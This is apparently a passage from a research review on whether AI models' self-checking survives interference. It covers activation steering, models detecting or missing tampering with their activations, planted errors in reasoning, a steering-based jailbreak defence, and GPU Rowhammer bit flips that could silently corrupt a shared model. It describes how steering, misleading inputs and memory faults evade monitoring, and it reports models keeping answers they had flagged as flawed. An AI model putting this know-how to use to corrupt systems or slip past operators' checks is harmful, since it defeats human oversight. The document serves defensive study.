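The first term counts the corrections that no longer happen. The second counts the right answers that are now safe from a mistaken revision.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 1,000 questions, and that its self-checking corrects 15% of its wrong answers but makes 1% of its right answers wrong.

| | Ordinary problems | An error planted in every problem |
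|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first | 200 | 1,000 |
| Corrected by checking | 30 | 150 |
| Right at first | 800 | 0 |
| Spoiled by checking | 8 | 0 |
| Loss if checking stops | 22 answers, or 2.2 points | 150 answers, or 15 points |

The model checks equally well in both columns, yet the loss is almost seven times as large when every problem starts with an error. An experiment with planted errors can show whether a model is able to correct mistakes, but not how much accuracy it would lose in ordinary use.

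Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, describes the same relationship and gives real counts. (This is not the Zhang who led the study of correctness probes.) Models revised their answers in a separate second pass, so the figures don't describe checks within a single chain of thought. A distilled reasoning model with 14 billion weights first answered 1,049 of 1,319 school mathematics problems correctly. The second pass corrected 130 wrong answers and made 44 right ones wrong, a net gain of 6.5 percentage points. For a 70-billion-weight model on a reading test, the second pass corrected 122 answers and made 159 wrong, so the model would have been slightly more accurate without it.

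The correction rate c also changes with the difficulty of the problem. Yan and colleagues sorted the MATH-500 problems by how often their 8-billion-weight model normally solved them. Suppressing reflection lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on the easy problems and 6.8 points on the medium ones, though there were only 41 medium problems. On the hard problems, accuracy fell by just 0.2 points. The model got most of these wrong with or without reflection, so suppressing it removed few corrections.

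A stronger model may lose less when its self-checking is turned down, because it makes fewer errors and those that remain may be harder for it to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three models got 94% of its answers right and corrected 16.7% of its errors, while the other two corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and one was the long-superseded GPT-3.5.

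A small loss in accuracy can more than double the number of errors. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B soon after its first answer, its score on MATH-500 fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, and its wrong answers rose from 13 to 28. In a sample of 50 answers, however, an operator would expect to see only one or two extra mistakes.

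## Can a model notice and resist interference with its activations?

A model might be better placed than its operator to notice interference, because it computes with the altered activations. If it could detect the change, it could correct its answer or raise an alarm.

Experiments with activation steering give limited evidence that a model can notice and resist interference with its activations. One large model sometimes interrupts an answer that steering has diverted and starts again. But it seems to rely mainly on reading what it has already written, and it recovers less often and less well while the steering continues. Training can also teach models to report steering, sometimes with very few false alarms, but in the most detailed test of such training, the models became easier to steer.

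### Starting an answer again

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models to explain 38 subjects, from adding fractions to folding a fitted sheet. While a model answered, they steered its activations towards an unrelated topic at every token. None of the five is a reasoning model. The largest, Llama-3.3-70B, has 70 billion weights, and the others have between 2 and 27 billion.

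The researchers took the topics from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to break a model's activations down into a large set of features. Many features correspond to a recognisable subject, such as cooking terms, and adding one to the activations steers the text towards that subject. The researchers adjusted the steering for each topic so that the model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 on average, compared with about 91 without steering. Another language model scored the attempts and marked every place where the answer explicitly started again.

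In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while being steered towards human body positions. Its first attempt, which scored 0, began by explaining that the method depends on whether you are standing or sitting. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sound explanation, which scored 75. The steering was still on during this second attempt, which included a stray reference to a law of optics.

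Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of its 4,877 steered responses. In 3.8% of responses, or about half of those with a restart, the last attempt was better than the first. The smaller models restarted in at most 1.2% of responses, and under 1% of their responses improved. There were no restarts in 7,892 responses without steering, so the steering must have led to the restarts. When the steering used directions derived from Wikipedia articles instead of autoencoder features, a similar share of responses improved (3.6%), though there were only 278 responses. McKenzie and colleagues can't say whether Llama-3.3-70B stands out because of its size, its architecture or its training.

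Even in this model, more than 96% of steered responses showed no successful restart. Some may have recovered without comment, which the scoring would have missed. The researchers tried a broader measure that would include gradual recoveries, but dropped it because it counted recoveries that a human rater did not find. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that a model's later layers pull disturbed activations back towards naturally occurring patterns, and that steering succeeds when it pushes the activations far enough to settle into a different natural pattern. If so, a model could recover from some interference without any sign of it in the text.

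The restarts also occurred only within a fairly narrow range of steering strengths. They were most common when the steering was just strong enough to pull answers off topic. Weaker steering had little effect, and stronger steering made the text repetitive or incoherent. An operator might notice incoherent text, but without any report from the model.

### Which parts and which training matter

McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 features in Llama-3.3-70B associated with staying on topic or leaving it. When they switched these features off during steering, the share of responses in which the model restarted fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, and successful restarts fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Its first attempts were about as good as before. Switching off randomly chosen features with similar levels of activity didn't reduce restarts, so the effect seems specific to this set.

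But about three-quarters of the restarts still occurred, which suggests that other parts of the model can also produce them. Around half of the 26 features were more active in off-topic text and the rest were not, yet switching off either kind reduced restarts. The researchers therefore don't claim to have found a monitoring circuit. They repeated the test on 20 new questions, and successful restarts fell from 5.0% to 3.8% with all 26 features off. The difference is about three responses in 240, too few to add much evidence.

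A written instruction had a much larger effect than switching off features. When the researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to watch for drift and return to the question, it restarted in 31.7% of responses, and the share of responses with a successful restart rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of restarts succeeded with or without the instruction. The experiment can't show whether the instruction made the model better at watching for drift or just made phrases like "wait" more likely.

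Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on invented examples of answers that go off topic, followed by an admission of the mistake and a new attempt. They trained it only on the correction, so that it wouldn't learn to go off topic. The more of these examples the training contained, the more often the model restarted under steering, but its restarts were no more likely to improve the answer. The researchers tested only one training recipe on one small model, and they didn't steer the model during training, which might have worked better.

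### A model that reads its own mistakes

A model might restart its answer because it has sensed the steering, or because it has read its own off-topic text and reacted to that. McKenzie and colleagues tested the second explanation, which is simpler. They took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers that Llama-3.3-70B had written under steering, and gave them to the same model, without steering, as if it had just written them.

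| | Restarted | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Steering off, off-topic opening supplied | 7.0% to 13.5% | about 95% |
| Steering on throughout, same questions | 2% to 3% | about 50% |

The unsteered model restarted more often, even though its activations contained nothing unusual except what the text itself produced. A model therefore doesn't need to detect steering to interrupt itself, because off-topic text is enough.

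The steered model's 2% to 3% is lower than the 7.4% in the main experiment because the researchers needed long off-topic openings, so they left out questions on which the model had corrected itself early. The comparison is also less precise than it looks in the table, because the researchers kept only overall figures for the steered runs, and the 95% is based on about 70 restarts, some of them probably from shorter and longer versions of the same opening.

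Still, multiplying the two columns gives a successful restart in only about 1% to 1.5% of responses with steering, compared with 7% to 13% without it. Steering seems to make the model less likely to react to a visible problem, and less able to fix it when it does react.

The researchers then asked why an answer stays on topic after a restart even though the steering continues. For 447 episodes of self-correction, they compared three kinds of steered text on a separate relevance scale. Text the model wrote from scratch averaged 8.7, text it wrote after being given an on-topic passage averaged 30.4, and the text that had actually followed the restarts averaged 54.5. Having recent on-topic text to read therefore accounts for about half of the improvement.

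The other half could come from the wording of the correction, or from a process inside the model that resists the steering. Selection may also explain part of it, because McKenzie and colleagues define these episodes as restarts that improved the answer. The highest score may therefore leave out failures, while the other two scores come from fresh attempts. Written text can also stabilise a safety check. *Beyond a Single Direction* found in May 2026 that a reasoning model's chain of thought can reinforce its refusal when someone disturbs its activations.

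### Asking a disturbed model to check itself

These results suggest that telling a model to check its work gives limited protection against interference. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to watch for drift made it try again far more often, but around half of its attempts still failed to improve the answer. An operator could easily mistake the extra restarts for better protection.

If the interference has stopped, the model is in much the same position as the unsteered model that received off-topic text, and once it reacts to a mistake, it has a good chance of repairing it. If the interference continues, it impairs the repair too. This is one reason to have a separate, undisturbed model check the text. Even the unsteered model restarted in at most 13.5% of cases, but nobody had asked it to look for problems.

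The experiment also made the problem unusually easy to see, because McKenzie and colleagues steered the models towards irrelevant topics. A passage about body positions is plainly out of place in an answer about probability, whereas a wrong number in a calculation may look like all the others. The researchers didn't try to make the models accept a wrong result or recheck their work less. Steering that reduced backtracking might leave nothing in the text for the model to react to.

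### Can a model report a change in its activations?

A model might still detect a disturbance that leaves no trace in its text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested for this in Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey told each model that a researcher might insert a "thought" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one. In some trials, Lindsey then steered the activations towards a concept, such as dust or poetry.

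A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the insertion and named the concept before writing the word in any other context. This rules out cases where the model merely notices its own odd choice of words. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, succeeded in about 20% of trials under the most favourable conditions and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion. Steering also didn't make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

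Lindsey calls the ability to detect injected concepts "highly unreliable and context-dependent". Sometimes the model denied detecting anything even though the concept had clearly influenced its answer. When steered towards "ocean", for example, it wrote that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm. Random directions were harder to detect than concepts. Opus 4.1 reported only 9 of 100, even when they were larger than the concept vectors. The explanation at the start of the test also seems to matter. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the insertion.

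Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how interference could make a check give the wrong result. Lindsey put an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also inserted the matching concept into its earlier activations, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Someone who can alter the activations may therefore be able to change both what a model writes and what it later reports about its intentions.

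Two later studies cast doubt on what the positive reports show. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that steering made one small model lean towards "yes" whatever they asked it, including whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The shift was the same for these questions as for questions about inserted thoughts, with a correlation of 0.999. A "yes" from this model was therefore no evidence that it had detected the steering. They got better evidence by steering the model while it read one of several sentences and asking it which sentence that was. A bias towards "yes" can't help a model answer that question, and models with 2 billion weights or more did better than chance under the best conditions.

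*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the written prompt, not a change to the activations, pushed the model towards a concept. Two open-weight models that had seemed to detect steering often labelled these trials as steering too. Even with "the prompt did it" as a third option, the models couldn't reliably tell the two causes apart. They may have detected that something was unusual without having any access to the cause. That ability could still be useful for security, but it would also produce false alarms whenever a customer sent a strange but harmless request.

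### The information is there, but the model may not report it

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the most negative result. Ferrara altered the activations of eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights, and compared the models' reports with those from sham trials in which nothing had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the reports distinguished real trials from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. Yet simple probes on the same activations detected the changes with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0% in the two models for which Ferrara gives these figures. One model always gave the same answer, but its stated confidence tended to be lower after a real change (AUROC 0.647).

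As in Yuan and colleagues' work on errors in reasoning, a tool that reads the activations works better than a question to the model.

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) got much better reports from eight larger models, with 8 to 36 billion weights. While the model read a sentence, they either set some of its activations to zero at random (dropout) or added random noise to them. This is closer to a hardware fault than steering towards a concept is, though it affects far more numbers than a single bit flip would.

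Given two sentences, every model could pick out the one whose activations had been disturbed at least about 80% of the time once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%. When the models saw only one sentence and answered yes or no, their false alarm rates ranged up to 12.6%. At the highest strengths that still left the models able to answer simple questions, five of the eight reported dropout at least 66% of the time and noise at least 95.9% of the time, and the other three did less well. Control questions showed that the disturbance wasn't simply making the models say "yes".

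These results may differ from Ferrara's because of the kind and size of the disturbance, the models, or the wording of the question. In each study, the researchers asked about the disturbance directly, so none of the studies shows that a model would give a warning without being asked during an ordinary task.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) offers an explanation of why models report so little interference. In Gemma3-27B, some features respond when steering disturbs the activations, while others in later layers promote the answer "no" by default. The model reports an insertion only when the first group suppresses the second strongly enough. Before it was trained to be an assistant, the model reported insertions in about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one.

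Suppressing the assistant's tendency to refuse raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. This suggests that the assistant could detect more than it reported, but suppressing refusal would be a poor defence because it weakens the assistant's safety check.

### Training models to detect steering

Several groups have tried to train models to detect interference with their activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that adding a single trained vector to the model raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training, without increasing false alarms. Hahami and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to identify which of ten sentences they had steered. Its average accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. An 8-billion-parameter model improved only from 16.8% to 28.3%.

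*Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) gives the fullest account of the benefits and costs. The researchers trained seven models to report whether someone had steered them and towards which concept. On new concepts, the best model detected 95.5% of the insertions and named the concept in 71.2%, while the weakest detected 43.3%. In the main test, no model gave a false alarm when nothing had changed, but one wrongly reported a concept in 6% of trials with random noise.

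The false-alarm rate of zero is uncertain because each evaluation included only 125 trials without steering. Zero false alarms in that many trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4%. In another test of one of these models, the rate was between 4% and 6%. Even at 1%, a service that handles a million requests a day would get 10,000 false alarms daily, and real interference would presumably be far rarer.

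The mathematics of detection also shows why training on one kind of steering may not protect against another. If v is the steering vector, Fonseca Rivera and Africa show that, under a simplified statistical model, the best detector computes a score:

s = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the list of activations the detector reads, μ is the expected activations for that input, and Σ describes how activations normally vary. The detector subtracts μ from h, gives less weight to directions in which activations normally vary a lot, and measures how much of the remainder points along v. A change along v gives a high score, but an equally large change in an unrelated direction may barely affect the score.

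The trained models detected new types of steering when the directions resembled those in their training, but almost never when they didn't. They had learned to recognise only certain kinds of disturbance, so we can infer little from a low false-alarm rate about how many unfamiliar disturbances they would miss.

Detecting the interference also didn't help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers on 150 factual questions, and succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often after the training than before it. In Gemma 2 9B, the success rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the reason is that strong steering often made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones gave the wrong answer fluently, which is harder for users to spot.

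The training also lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%, although a weaker version of the same training recovered some of the loss. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of harmful requests before the training and 23% after it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that a model's report of steering and its answer depend on separate computations, so detecting the steering does nothing to cancel it. They think a model would have to be trained to give correct answers despite steering, and nobody in these studies tried that.

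### Resistance to useful steering

A model that learned to resist interference might also resist changes that its operator wanted. Developers can use steering to make a model more truthful or less likely to produce harmful text, and Chang and colleagues suggested strengthening reflection this way as a defence. McKenzie and colleagues warn that the resistance they observed could hinder such measures, because the model cannot distinguish beneficial steering from an attack.

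They suggest that an operator could use written instructions to adjust the resistance, raising it against attacks or lowering it where steering is useful. In their tests, they raised it but didn't try to lower it. They also steered only towards harmless, unrelated topics, so it isn't known whether a model would resist a push towards a harmful answer more or less strongly than a push away from one.

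## Can an input alone weaken self-checking?

Text alone can make a model check its work less, and a model can flag an answer as doubtful and still keep it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers inserted mistakes into a model's own reasoning, which users of a hosted model usually can't do. Reasoning models mostly recovered from a single wrong step on problems they could already solve, but did much worse when researchers gave them a complete wrong solution. None of these experiments found an input that turns off self-checking in general.

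### How text changes activations

Every prompt changes a model's activations, because the model computes them from the text it has read. If someone adds a sentence before a question, the attention heads have new keys and values to read, so the activations for the question change even though its wording doesn't. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes the effect of a prompt in this way, as a change to the activations:

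Δ = h(s + x) − h(x)

h(x) denotes the activations at some token when the model reads the text x, and h(s + x) denotes the activations at the same token when the extra text s comes first. Activation steering can add any vector to the activations, but someone who can only send text is limited to the changes the model computes from that text.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that prompts almost surely cannot reproduce the exact activations that steering produces. A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and so is the number of points in the activation space that they can reach. The probability that steering moves the activations to exactly one of those points is zero. The proof covers both random vectors and the usual kind, computed as the difference between two averages. Even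 if someone chooses a vector to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

Mishra and colleagues also tested three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion weights, none of them a reasoning model. The researchers could recover a prompt exactly from its ordinary activations, but the same method failed at the first token with steered activations.

The theorem rules out only exact matches, and activations that are merely close to each other may still produce the same text. It also doesn't cover quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory, although a test on one quantized model gave the same result. And an input might produce the same behaviour through quite different activations. An ordinary user might therefore still be able to weaken self-checking with an input alone, although the steering experiments don't show what such a user could do.

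An attack through the input needs no special access and leaves the weights and memory intact. Because the model is computing correctly from misleading text, integrity checks that compare the weights or memory with their expected values cannot detect the attack.

### Missing, keeping or correcting a mistake

A model that processes a mistaken step may fail to detect the mistake, detect it but keep the wrong answer, or correct it. The final answer doesn't always show which happened. A wrong answer could result from either of the first two, and the model may reach a right answer without correcting the mistake if it never used the mistaken step.

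Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions a model had answered correctly and altered one step of its written reasoning. They deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The table shows how often it then reached a wrong answer.

| Model | School mathematics | General knowledge | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
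| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The DeepSeek model is the only reasoning model of the three, and it was misled least often on the two harder sets. The comparison is rough because Jia and Mu selected the DeepSeek examples differently. The figures for hard reasoning are probably too high, since the automatic scoring marked some right answers as wrong. In a random sample of Gemma's continuations, people counted 24% as errors, while the automatic scoring counted 44%.

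Task difficulty mattered far more than the type of mistake. When Jia and Mu altered numbers, Gemma went wrong 3.9% of the time on school mathematics and 64.5% of the time on multi-step arithmetic. This pattern may not be general, because in Phan and colleagues' experiments Qwen3-4B openly corrected planted errors more often on harder competition problems (81.9%) than on school problems (42.7%).

Jia and Mu also used a language model as a judge to separate cases where the reasoning model openly corrected the altered step from cases where it ignored the step and still got the right answer. The share classed as ignoring the step ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the judge's instructions. A published rate of self-correction can therefore depend heavily on how the researchers define a correction.

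### How well reasoning models recover

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) report the most encouraging results in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic that all the models could solve. They altered each model's reasoning in seven ways, including adding a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, and sampled eight continuations each time. For nearly all the problems, most continuations still reached the right answer. The smallest model did worst. The two strongest stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps in a row.

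Recovery takes extra computation. A wrong step made the reasoning 9% to 32% longer in eight of the models and almost five times as long in the ninth.

In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, with phrases such as "wait". The share rose just after most alterations and returned to normal within about five sentences. But when the researchers reworded a model's reasoning without changing its content, the share fell to about 8%, and accuracy dropped more consistently than with any other alteration.

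Of these results, this one comes closest to weakening self-checking with text alone, since the reworded text contained no mistake. But the rewording still required control over the model's own reasoning, and accuracy generally remained high. Rewording also made most models' reasoning much shorter, so reduced doubt may not be the only reason for the loss.

Yang, Lee and colleagues found much weaker recovery in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion weights, in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025). They gave these models a complete line of reasoning, written by a weaker model, that ended in a wrong answer. Accuracy fell sharply. A cue to think again helped considerably, but the models still did far worse than when they solved the problems from scratch. One wrong step in otherwise sound reasoning is presumably easier to overcome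 than a whole solution that reaches a wrong answer, which may explain most of the disagreement.

Other experiments fall between these two. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), a wrong first step typically lowered models' accuracy by 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points, but it did not lower the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-235B. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors reduced the accuracy of every model tested except DeepSeek-R1, which was also the largest. However, Yang and colleagues found that short, irrelevant passages distracted larger models more easily than smaller ones.

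### When a model notices a problem but keeps its answer

Non-reasoning models often show no sign of noticing their own mistakes. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) asked four of them to state their confidence after every step of a mathematics problem. Their average confidence at the first wrong step was still between 95% and 99.9%.

Here too, the activations predict errors better than the text does. Yuan and colleagues trained a probe that used the activations from a model's first step alone to predict whether the final answer would be wrong. It achieved an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used only the text.

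Models also often fail to act on the problems they notice. *CausalT5k* (2026) gave five models claims about cause and effect that contained a flaw, such as a hidden common cause. The models named the flaw in 77% to 91% of cases, but in roughly half of all cases their final answer didn't fit their diagnosis. Llama 3.3 70B named the flaw most often, in 91.2% of cases, but it named the flaw and answered accordingly in only 41.7%.

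*TuringSpace* (2026) reports an even larger gap for open-weight reasoning models working on visual puzzles. When a model had formed a wrong belief, for example by misreading the screen, the model questioned that belief in its reasoning at least once in 89.4% of attempts but abandoned it in only 7.5%.

The flaws in *CausalT5k* were planted as traps, whereas the models in *TuringSpace* formed their wrong beliefs themselves. Neither study altered a model's reasoning. Both show that an operator who counts expressions of doubt could greatly overestimate how many errors a model corrects.

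### Mistakes that arrive in the prompt

An attacker who can only send input usually can't edit a model's reasoning. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that the interfaces of proprietary frontier models don't allow it. The attacker has to put the mistake in a message, document or tool result that the model will read. Jia and Mu suggest that their experiments also represent such cases, but a model may be more critical of outside text than of its own.

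An attacker who is limited to the input may have a harder task than the researchers who edited the reasoning itself, because models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct in text from someone else. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a rate for this "blind spot" of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average of 64.5% for fourteen open models.

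In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of mistakes in the prompt by supplying earlier reasoning in which they had changed one digit of a result. On six word problems, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the altered result whenever they gave an answer. OpenAI's o1 did so about a third of the time, and o3-mini never did. In one multiplication, a model calculated the partial results correctly but gave the altered total as their sum.

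Warning the models that the supplied reasoning might be wrong helped DeepSeek-R1 somewhat and o1 fully. It made no difference to Kimi k1.5 or Doubao, and o3-mini did worse with it. Six problems are far too few to rank these models, and newer models have since replaced them, but the experiment shows that a mistake in the prompt could override a calculation that a model was able to do.

An operator also can't rely on a model to report that someone has tampered with its reasoning. Napa and colleagues tested whether four large open-weight reasoning models could detect insertions, deletions and rewordings in their reasoning, which were not necessarily mistakes. The models generally did only modestly better than chance when warned about possible changes, and no better than chance without a warning.

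### Adding doubt as a defence

Some text might instead make a model doubt its reasoning more. When von Recum and colleagues added the word "wait" after an alteration, recovery on the logic problems usually improved by a few percentage points. The largest average gain was 20.5 points, when the alteration was irrelevant reasoning inserted near the start.

In Theron's experiments, models corrected a wrong step more often, by 3.7 to 22.5 points, when it carried a stated confidence of 10% instead of 95%. But when a correct step carried low confidence, the models sometimes abandoned valid work, and the share of problems they solved fell by up to 22.8 points.

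Whether added doubt helps depends, as with self-checking itself, on how often there is an error to correct. If a warning on a wrong step helps as much as a warning on a correct step hurts, warnings help overall only when more than half of them fall on wrong steps. Most steps are usually correct, so adding a warning to every step would do more harm than good. The defence therefore needs a way to identify suspect steps, such as a probe that monitors the model as it runs.

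*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that training on artificial mistakes didn't teach models to correct their own errors, even when the examples covered a wide range of plausible mistakes. Phan and colleagues had more success with steering. They calculated how activations differed between answers that recovered from a planted error and ordinary correct answers, then added that difference to the models' activations as they ran, which made the models better at identifying mistakes.

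### Self-Guard

Other published work finds that surrounding context can weaken the internal signal of a safety check, which concerns whether to refuse a request rather than whether an answer is correct. In *Self-Guard*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a defence that strengthens this check. They argue that reasoning models often recognise a harmful request but comply anyway, much as the models in *CausalT5k* named a flaw and then ignored it.

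Self-Guard first adds reminders to behave responsibly before and after the user's message. It then amplifies the effect of those reminders by steering. To find the direction, Zheng and colleagues ran 1,000 harmful requests with and without the reminders and compared the average activations:

v = average h(with reminders) − average h(without reminders)

While the model answers, Self-Guard keeps the reminders in place and adds a multiple of v to the activations. This makes the shift larger than the text alone would produce and needs no retraining.

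Zheng and colleagues tested Self-Guard on three Qwen3 reasoning models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The table gives results for the largest model. The first three rows show how often it produced harmful content, and the last three show its accuracy on ordinary tasks.

| Test | No defence | Reminders only | Self-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 38.0% | 6.8% | 3.0% |
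| WildJailbreak (disguised requests) | 33.1% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| FORTRESS (disguised requests) | 47.2% | 14.4% | 11.2% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 80.0% | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 92.8% | 94.2% | 92.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 75.6% | 74.2% | 74.2% |

Most of the gain came from the reminders. Steering added more in the smallest model, where it cut harmful answers on HarmBench from 12.0% to 4.8%. Another defence, ReasoningGuard, did slightly better than Self-Guard on FORTRESS at all three model sizes.

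The loss of usefulness was mostly small. The drop on AIME was two problems, which looks large as a percentage because the test has only 30. The smallest model also lost 4 points on graduate-level science questions. On a test of whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests, Self-Guard scored better than no defence (0.910 against 0.871 for the largest model, where 1 is perfect), but the reminders alone scored higher, at 0.931.

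There is weaker evidence that Self-Guard closes a gap between recognising harm and refusing. Zheng and colleagues counted a model as aware of a risk if its reasoning contained words such as "harmful" or "misleading". The reminders contain both words, so a model that merely repeated its instructions would count as aware.

It is also unclear whether Self-Guard was tested against an adversary who knew about it. Zheng and colleagues call two of their attacks adaptive and generated attack prompts for each model, but they don't say whether Self-Guard was on when they generated them. An attack designed for the unprotected model might fail simply because the reminders change the text around it. A stricter test would let the attacker study the protected model and keep adjusting the input in response to its answers.

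Zheng and colleagues didn't test whether Self-Guard helps a model catch its own mistakes, and the mathematics scores give no sign that it does. To protect self-checking in the same way, a developer would need a different direction, perhaps like the one Phan and colleagues found, and would have to measure how often it makes the model abandon correct work.

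## Can someone who shares the hardware corrupt a running model, and would its answers show it?

On some shared workstation graphics processors (GPUs), one customer can flip bits in another customer's data in memory. Researchers have used this to ruin the accuracy of image classifiers, but nobody has publicly used it to corrupt a KV cache shared by many users of a language model. In a large simulation of the KV cache attack, most of the model's correct answers stayed correct, and those that became wrong looked much like its ordinary mistakes. An operator who monitored only the answers would probably miss the corruption.

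### What one flipped bit does to a number

Many language models store their numbers in bfloat16, a format that uses 16 bits for each number. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent, which sets the overall size, and seven give the fraction, which sets the finer value. If s, e and f stand for these three parts, an ordinary number has the value:

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f/128)

For 0.75, s = 0, e = 126 and f = 64, which gives 2^(−1) × 1.5. The effect of a flip depends heavily on which bit it changes.

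| Bit flipped | Stored bits (sign, exponent, fraction) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01111110 1000000 | 0.75 |
| Sign | 1 01111110 1000000 | −0.75 |
| Top fraction bit | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 11111110 1000000 | about 2.6 × 10^38 |

Flipping the top fraction bit changes a number by between a quarter and a half of its size. Flipping the top exponent bit usually multiplies or divides it by 2^128, so a small number becomes enormous and a large one becomes nearly zero.

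The effect also depends on the token's attention share, a_j. If a flip changes one number in the stored value of token j from v to v′, the matching number in an attention head's output changes by:

change = a_j × (v′ − v)

Suppose the head gives this token a share of 1%. Changing 0.75 to 0.5 then changes the output by only 0.0025, which may have no visible effect. Changing it to 2.6 × 10^38 changes the output by about 2.6 × 10^36, which far outweighs everything else the model is computing. The text then usually turns into nonsense, which is easy to notice.

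### Rowhammer on graphics processors

Researchers have studied Rowhammer in the memory of ordinary processors since 2014. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to show it on a separate graphics processor, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card. They flipped only eight bits in the four sections of memory they tested, but they report on the project's website that a single flip in a weight cut the accuracy of each of five image classifiers from as high as 80% to below 1%.

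The attacker needed no special privileges, only the ability to run programs on a GPU that customers take turns using. The victim's data had to be in the same section of memory as the attacker's, and ECC had to be off. Some large cloud services let customers turn ECC off, which they might do because ECC can slow the A6000 by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of its memory.

NVIDIA confirmed the problem and advised customers to turn on ECC. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, the advice covered workstation and data-centre products from seven families. This was sound at the time, because every flip the researchers had found was a single-bit error that ECC could correct.

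ECC of this kind corrects one wrong bit in a block of data and detects two, but it can miss three. The reason is easier to see in a simplified version that stores every bit as four copies, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. The table shows what can happen to a stored 0.

| Bits flipped | Memory now holds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | 0000 is the nearest valid pattern, so the hardware restores it |
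| Two | 0011 | 0000 and 1111 are equally near, so the hardware can only report an error |
| Three | 0111 | 1111 is now the nearest, so the hardware "corrects" the 0 to a 1 |

Real codes use far fewer extra bits but work on the same principle. Any two valid patterns differ in at least four bits, so three flips can leave the data one bit away from a valid but wrong pattern. The hardware then flips that fourth bit and passes on wrong data without a warning, which engineers call silent data corruption.

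### GPUThor and the limits of ECC

Three further attacks in 2026 let an ordinary user of a GPU take control of the host computer, but ECC was enough to stop all three. In August, the GPUHammer team and a fourth researcher published a much stronger attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). They tested four NVIDIA workstation GPUs, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, they flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte, compared with 16 in GPUHammer.

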